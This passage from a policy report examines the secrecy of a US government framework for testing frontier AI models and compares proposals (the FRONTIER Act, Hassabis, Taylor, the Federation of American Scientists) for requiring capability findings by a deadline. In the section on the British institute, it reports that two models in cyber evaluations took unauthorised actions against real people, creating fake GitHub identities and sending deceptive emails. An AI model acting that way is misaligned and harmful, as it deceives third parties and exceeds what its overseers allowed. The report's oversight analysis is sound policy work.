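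The index lists the framework as seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The messages concern partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", and the first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the government finished the framework. Officials were therefore already treating at least one model as covered, or something close to it. The index doesn't identify the model or show whether the NSA's director had made a formal determination. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on its own scale in September, but these records don't show whether the government agrees.

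The national security exemption is also hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. It protects properly classified information, and the official seemed to be describing an unclassified document. Perhaps someone classified it later, or only some passages are classified. In the second case, the law would normally require the government to release the rest, but according to the letter, the government can't reasonably separate any of it.

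As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed. A judge in such a case can read the withheld pages privately before deciding. But even if Protect Democracy wins completely, it might not get any test results, because the narrowed request covers the rules, the partners and the legal authority, but not the NSA's assessments.

### What members of Congress know

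Legislators have had to rely on largely the same newspaper stories as everyone else. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June about "reports" that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. His source was the *Journal* article. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he accepts that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology and praises the NSA's expertise, but asks the administration to let CAISI keep working and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues mainly that published findings help other researchers and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

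Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why CAISI had lost two leaders, removed documents about its testing agreements and been blocked from publishing its assessments. He also asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly left those findings out of its latest evaluations. Khanna, too, cites press reports for the basic facts.

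Neither letter asks for the framework. Budd wrote before it existed, and Khanna was asking about CAISI. The Center for American Progress reports that several senators did write to the administration about it. Members of the intelligence committees may have had unreported classified briefings, but Khanna, as ranking member of a committee on China, would be an obvious person to brief about Chinese AI models, and he was still asking in August.

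The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. By then, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would matter a great deal to outsiders because much of the published evidence on American models comes from the British government's tests.

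### The case for secrecy, and the replies

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, which few critics are asking to see. A good cyber benchmark contains realistic targets and ways of checking whether an attack has worked, so a hostile government could use it to train its own models. If the questions were published, developers' models might also learn the answers, which would spoil the test.

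There is also a fair case for hiding the trusted partners' names. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to look for it. The government also says it derived the list from companies' confidential customer lists. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government itself becomes a more attractive target as it collects sensitive details of unreleased models.

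A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best placed to game the threshold are among the few outsiders who may learn about it, though some of their own engineers may not. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, argues that laboratory staff have a right to know how the system works and that most of them lack security clearances. This critic dislikes the order because it might lead to licensing, so people who want stricter rules are not the only ones who object to the secrecy.

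As a compromise, the government could publish its results without its methods. It could state which version it tested and when, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the model crossed the threshold, while keeping the questions private, as CAISI did with PortBench.

Publishing only the results would still give outsiders clues about the secret threshold. Suppose the government announced that a model scoring 40% on a public hacking test was not covered and that one scoring 90% was. Outsiders could guess that the threshold corresponds to a score somewhere in between, and each new announcement would narrow the range. The harm would be small, because an attacker choosing a model can already read OpenAI's account of Astra's browser attack and would gain little from learning that the NSA also found the model highly capable.

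The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework. Judging by what the order requires, it should mostly contain procedure, such as how a company submits a model and who must keep what confidential. Some of that, such as how reviewers store a model, could help a thief. The legal basis for the scheme could not help one, though the government has an ordinary interest in keeping its lawyers' advice private. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" can't govern so important a technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

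No one has shown that corruption has occurred. But officials who choose which companies get a valuable product early can use that power to do favours, and without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company was chosen for security reasons or as a favour.

### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute faces the same dangers but publishes much more, including how closed American models performed on its simulated attacks. Developers also publish some of its findings. Transformer observes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI.

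The institute has also published results that reflected badly on its own controls. Nolan reports that in cyber evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It named both models and gave the count, adding that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

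Funding explains some of the difference, since a bigger staff can write more reports. CAISI, the American centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, though a government loan raises that to $15 million this year. But before June CAISI had completed reports ready to publish, and withholding a completed report saves very little money.

The British institute has published results on closed models for years and kept the cooperation of their developers, so it is difficult to argue that any disclosure at all would wreck the American scheme. Its example doesn't prove that the NSA could safely publish everything. The institute also chooses what to release, and it cannot make a developer submit a model or act on a finding. Its reports mostly measure what a model did on particular tasks, so a reader who wants to know whether the model is too dangerous to release has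 to find a threshold elsewhere.

### What the test leaves out

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* concludes from the leaks that the framework doesn't seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so the company and the government assess Claude models for different abilities, and their determinations can't be used to check each other.

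Nothing in the test concerns children or medical accuracy. The order does mention rural hospitals, which might use covered models to defend their computers. A hospital with that access would have reason to think the model was good at finding software flaws, but would have learned nothing about whether it could recognise sepsis.

The government may also never get to examine an important model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Nolan's sources indicate that the framework leaves out open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies that are close behind the American leaders. CAISI has tested some of these separately, but anyone can keep using them whatever the tests find.

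Another gap is models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If companies submit only models that are nearly ready to launch, the NSA would see such a model late, or perhaps not at all if the company never meant to release it. The order also has no provision for retesting a model after release, although better tools and further training can make the same model better at carrying out attacks.

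## Ways to require a determination by a deadline

Nobody in the United States or Europe has to decide by a fixed date whether a particular model has reached a capability level. Several plans from 2026 would move towards such a duty. A mechanism that worked would need six parts:

1. An event that starts the clock, such as a release, an update or a serious incident.
2. A deadline for the finding itself. Illinois, for example, sets a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit.
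3. A decider that doesn't depend on the developer.
4. Enough access to test the model with its safeguards off.
5. A public result, including which version the decider tested and whether it crossed the threshold.
6. A consequence if the deadline passes without a finding.

In a critique of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator couldn't block a release and that developers could release their systems if the deadline passed. This rule protects a company from an agency that never answers, but it also gives the company no reason to help the evaluator finish.

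### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor, describes its main mechanism in Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The government would license private "independent verification organisations" to monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Hadfield helped to invent this kind of organisation, so she isn't a neutral judge of it.

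On 23 July, the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The act turns one part of the draft into a bill, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In late August, one sponsor was still pressing for the committee to amend and vote on it in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

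The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the following steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules for licensing verifiers.
2. A "very large" developer hires a licensed verifier. This means a company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past three years.
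3. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports on whether the developer's safeguards and risk management are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It has to explain its redactions, and federal and state officials can challenge them.
5. A developer that doesn't hire a verifier, withholds access or fails to publish can be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

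$1 million is about a fifth of average daily revenue for the smallest developer in this group and less than 2% for one with annual revenue of $20 billion.

The weak point is the start date, because the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first verifier with room for a client. Developers get a year to hire a verifier from the day the Under Secretary grants that licence. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, the rules came out on 31 July and the first such licence followed on 1 November, developers could wait until 1 November 2028 to hire. If the first report then took the full six months, the public might not see it until 31 May 2029. If no suitable verifier ever got a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

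The verifier judges whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is slightly different from what a policymaker might ask. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon might pass because its classifiers worked well, and the verifier wouldn't have to judge the underlying capability in the report. But the verifier can criticise the developer's whole framework, including its thresholds, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do.

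The bill also improves on the state laws in other ways. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. Violating a suspension order could cost $10 million a day.

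In exchange, states would lose much of their power over frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft's three-year limit on state laws and quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the duties in those laws lapsed as soon as the bill passed, up to a year could pass before the federal requirements for frameworks and annual compliance audits took effect.

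### Proposals outside Congress

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. The essay starts from his belief that AI with all of the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision.

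Companies would at first submit models voluntarily. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gives the period as up to 30 days before release, while Fortune (2026) gives it as at least 30 days. Only the first version would let a company hand over its model the day before launch. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would be "required to pass" them before release in the United States, in Hassabis's words (quoted by SiliconANGLE).

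Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours a stricter system, with a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). If the agency had to approve every model, a developer could not release one until the agency responded. Congress would then need to set a deadline for the agency as well, or a slow official could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

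Hassabis hoped his proposed body would be working by the end of 2026. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 4 December the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported a White House announcement that AI companies had agreed to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). The January deadline is for writing standards and doesn't oblige anyone to reach a finding about a model by then.

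Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal testing centre in 2023, would rather have the government keep doing the measuring. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he proposes that the centre publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the classified test. Its engineers would work inside the AI companies to find problems during development, as chipmakers test a wafer at each step instead of only at the end. Federal agencies would then buy only AI systems that come with evidence from the public tier, including what the testers checked and how uncertain the results are. Taylor would start with a few pilot purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) similarly suggests that federal contracts should depend on an evaluation completed before deployment.

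In October, the Federation of American Scientists published a narrower plan by Mingyan Liu to fix the classified test under Executive Order 14409. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test models that companies volunteer. For each standard, they would report to the government whether a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined". The NSA's director would still make the final decision, and the report would be classified.

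| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis | Taylor | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that starts the clock | The calendar, or evidence that overturns an earlier report | A planned release | None, except perhaps a federal purchase | A developer volunteers a model |
| Deadline | Six months, or seven days after a verifier decides an earlier report no longer holds | Before release, once compulsory | None | None for the decision |
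| Independent decider | Partly: the developer hires the verifier | Partly: the industry funds the body | Yes | Yes, but inside the security agencies |
| Access | Broad, and required by law | Voluntary at first | Broad, if companies admit the engineers | Direct access to volunteered models |
| Public result | A redacted report | At least a pass, once compulsory | Yes | No |
| Consequence for silence | Daily fines | None at first, then no release | Lost federal sales | None |

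### One model and two updates

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March and updates it on 1 May and 1 July. The May update accidentally gives the model a dangerous biological skill. Assume each proposal is already in force and working.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would publish its own report on 1 March. It is less clear whether it would have to publish another in May. The bill requires one for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Further training that made the model more capable might not count, unless the Under Secretary's rules covered it.

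If the verifier last reported on 1 February, its next regular report would be due by 1 August and public by 31 August. By then, customers would have been using the dangerous May version, or its successor, for four months.

The government could learn of the problem much sooner. If the verifier decided on 10 May that the update had invalidated its earlier finding, it would have to tell the company and the Under Secretary by 17 May. The company would then have a week to propose a remedy and the verifier another week to judge it, and the government would have both answers by 7 June. But the bill requires only the regular reports to be published, so a parent or a hospital could keep using the model all summer without hearing about the problem.

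Hassabis's compulsory phase would be quicker. The public would know from the model's release on 1 March that it had passed. The phase would catch the May problem only if updates needed a new test. If each test took 30 days and the company updated the model every two months, a version would be under review about half the time.

Taylor's engineers might spot the new skill in April, while the company was still training the update. No rule would require them to tell the public by a set date, although an agency buying the model in June could demand the result as a condition of sale. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the government might know before 1 March if the company volunteered the model.

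| Proposal | Latest date for a public finding on the March version | Latest date for the May version |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 31 August | 31 August |
| Hassabis, voluntary phase | None | None |
| Hassabis, compulsory phase | 1 March | 1 May, if updates need a new test |
| Taylor | None | None |
| Federation of American Scientists | None | None |

Two small amendments to the FRONTIER Act would improve its result in this example. Congress could extend the publication duty to the seven-day reports, with the same redactions, and require a new assessment whenever a model's weights change. The first amendment would cost almost nothing. The second could be expensive because companies alter their models often, so it would need a test, outside the company's control, for deciding which changes matter.

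### Who pays the evaluators, and who picks them

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would work for the company it judges. There are few very large AI developers, so each would be an important client. A verifier with two clients paying equal fees would lose half its income if one left for a more lenient competitor.

The bill partly protects against this. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, though it's hard to see how a firm whose clients are all AI companies would prove that. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom, the group where Hadfield and her colleagues developed the idea, sees the threat of losing a licence as a way to keep competing verifiers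 honest.

The threat is weaker than it sounds, because a verifier's mistake might be discovered only after a disaster. Victims also couldn't sue unless they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused a death or serious injury. That immunity is probably reasonable, because a small non-profit couldn't pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe and might refuse the work without that protection.

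Pooled funding, as in Hassabis's plan, would stop one company from punishing a strict evaluator by taking its money elsewhere. Taylor objects that it still "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". If the three companies reportedly planning a standards authority supplied all its money and chose its board, they could weaken a test that all three disliked. Federal supervision would help as long as the regulator could overrule the board.

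Public funding replaces dependence on developers with dependence on politicians. Officials have already told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on models. The research centres in the Federation of American Scientists' plan can't take developers' money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they wouldn't be very independent of the official who makes the decision.

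It may be easier to change who chooses the evaluator than who pays for it. One of Miles Brundage's suggestions for Illinois is that companies pay for audits without selecting the auditor. The Under Secretary could do this by assigning licensed verifiers to developers for fixed terms. A verifier would then gain nothing by pleasing the developer, although the official making the assignments would also need oversight.

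In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage says that insurers, investors and large customers could also pay for audits or insist on them. An insurer that has to cover a company's losses has good reason to want an accurate assessment, but much less reason to publish it. Brundage's institute, AVERI, takes money from an AI insurance company, from Fathom, and from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies.

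### Objections to setting a deadline

**There aren't enough evaluators.** Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance skills, and that AI companies can offer them much more money. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from audit firms, security testers, AI safety groups and universities. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the talent already exists in organisations such as METR and SecureBio, and that a legal requirement would create steady work for it. That seems plausible over several years. In the first year, though, the countdown to the deadline would start for every very large developer once one verifier was licensed, even if it had room for only one client, so some developers might find nobody to hire.

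The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* estimates that the federation's plan would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, at a running cost of $20 million to $50 million, or roughly $1.5 million each. Anthropic and OpenAI made at least five major releases between 9 June and 17 November 2026, a rate of about 11 a year, so 15 evaluations would leave only four for all other developers combined. The plan would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of what Congress allows the Defense Department's research centres. CAISI's much smaller budget may also grow. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding.

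The best argument against requiring a simple pass or fail by a fixed date is that the tests aren't ready. A hurried evaluator with poor tests may find no problems, and people may mistake that result for proof of safety. Hadfield accepts that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that the most important parts of OpenAI's blueprint relied on methods that don't exist.

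It is a weaker argument against requiring an honest answer by that date. The federation's "undetermined" would be such an answer, and so would a statement of how much remains unmeasured, which Taylor requires. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves the technical standards out of the statute, so verifiers can improve their methods. An undetermined result still needs a consequence, such as keeping the stricter safeguards in place until someone resolves it. Otherwise a developer could benefit from making its model hard to test.

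**Small companies can't afford an evaluation.** An evaluation costing $1.5 million would be 3% of revenue for a company earning $50 million, and 0.03% for one earning $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring a verifier only for the largest developers, though smaller ones that train frontier models would still publish basic reports and report incidents. Secrecy can also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left out developers of open-source models when it previewed its framework, so those developers can't prepare for the rules.

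Delay is a more serious problem for large developers, but a rule that applied to every competitor would reduce the disadvantage, at least within the United States.

In response to the objection that publishing the findings will help attackers, Taylor says the question was settled long ago in cryptography, where the algorithms protecting federal systems are public and trusted partly for that reason. The comparison holds only in part, because published test questions soon lose their value, while a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works. For the classified test, Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which the threshold for deciding which models need review is public but the tests used to review them are secret.

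### What parents and clinicians would get

The FRONTIER Act covers much the same catastrophic risks as the state laws, so a verifier wouldn't need to check how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager or whether it recognises a worsening asthma attack. The federation's plan covers cyberattacks. Hassabis's plan also targets the few models that could cause a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws protecting minors, so parents would keep the protections they have now. It would also leave states free to regulate how hospitals and other organisations use AI. Hadfield mentions that some states are building voluntary markets in which companies can have verifiers check them for everyday risks, including chatbots that might steer a teenager towards self-harm. Because these checks are voluntary, a company with a bad product could decline them.

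Taylor's plan would help both groups most, because child safety is one of the first subjects he wants the public tier to cover. The purchasing rule would help families less, because the federal government doesn't buy teenagers' ChatGPT accounts. But a school district could refuse to buy a system without the same evidence.

Clinicians might benefit more from government purchasing rules. If the federal government's hospitals for veterans bought only diagnostic tools with public test results, a two-doctor practice could read those results for free. The results would still describe veterans, who are mostly men and often older, so a children's clinic would learn much less from them.

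A state could apply the six parts to children's chatbots without waiting for Congress. When a company put a new model on under-18 accounts, it would have to give a tester chosen by the state access to test accounts. Within 14 days of the change, the tester would run a fixed set of conversations, including some lasting several days, and publish how often the chatbot missed a crisis. If the company withheld access, it would have to keep children on the previous model. Fourteen days is too short to study months of companionship, but the test would give parents a result for the version their child is using, which none of the federal proposals would do.
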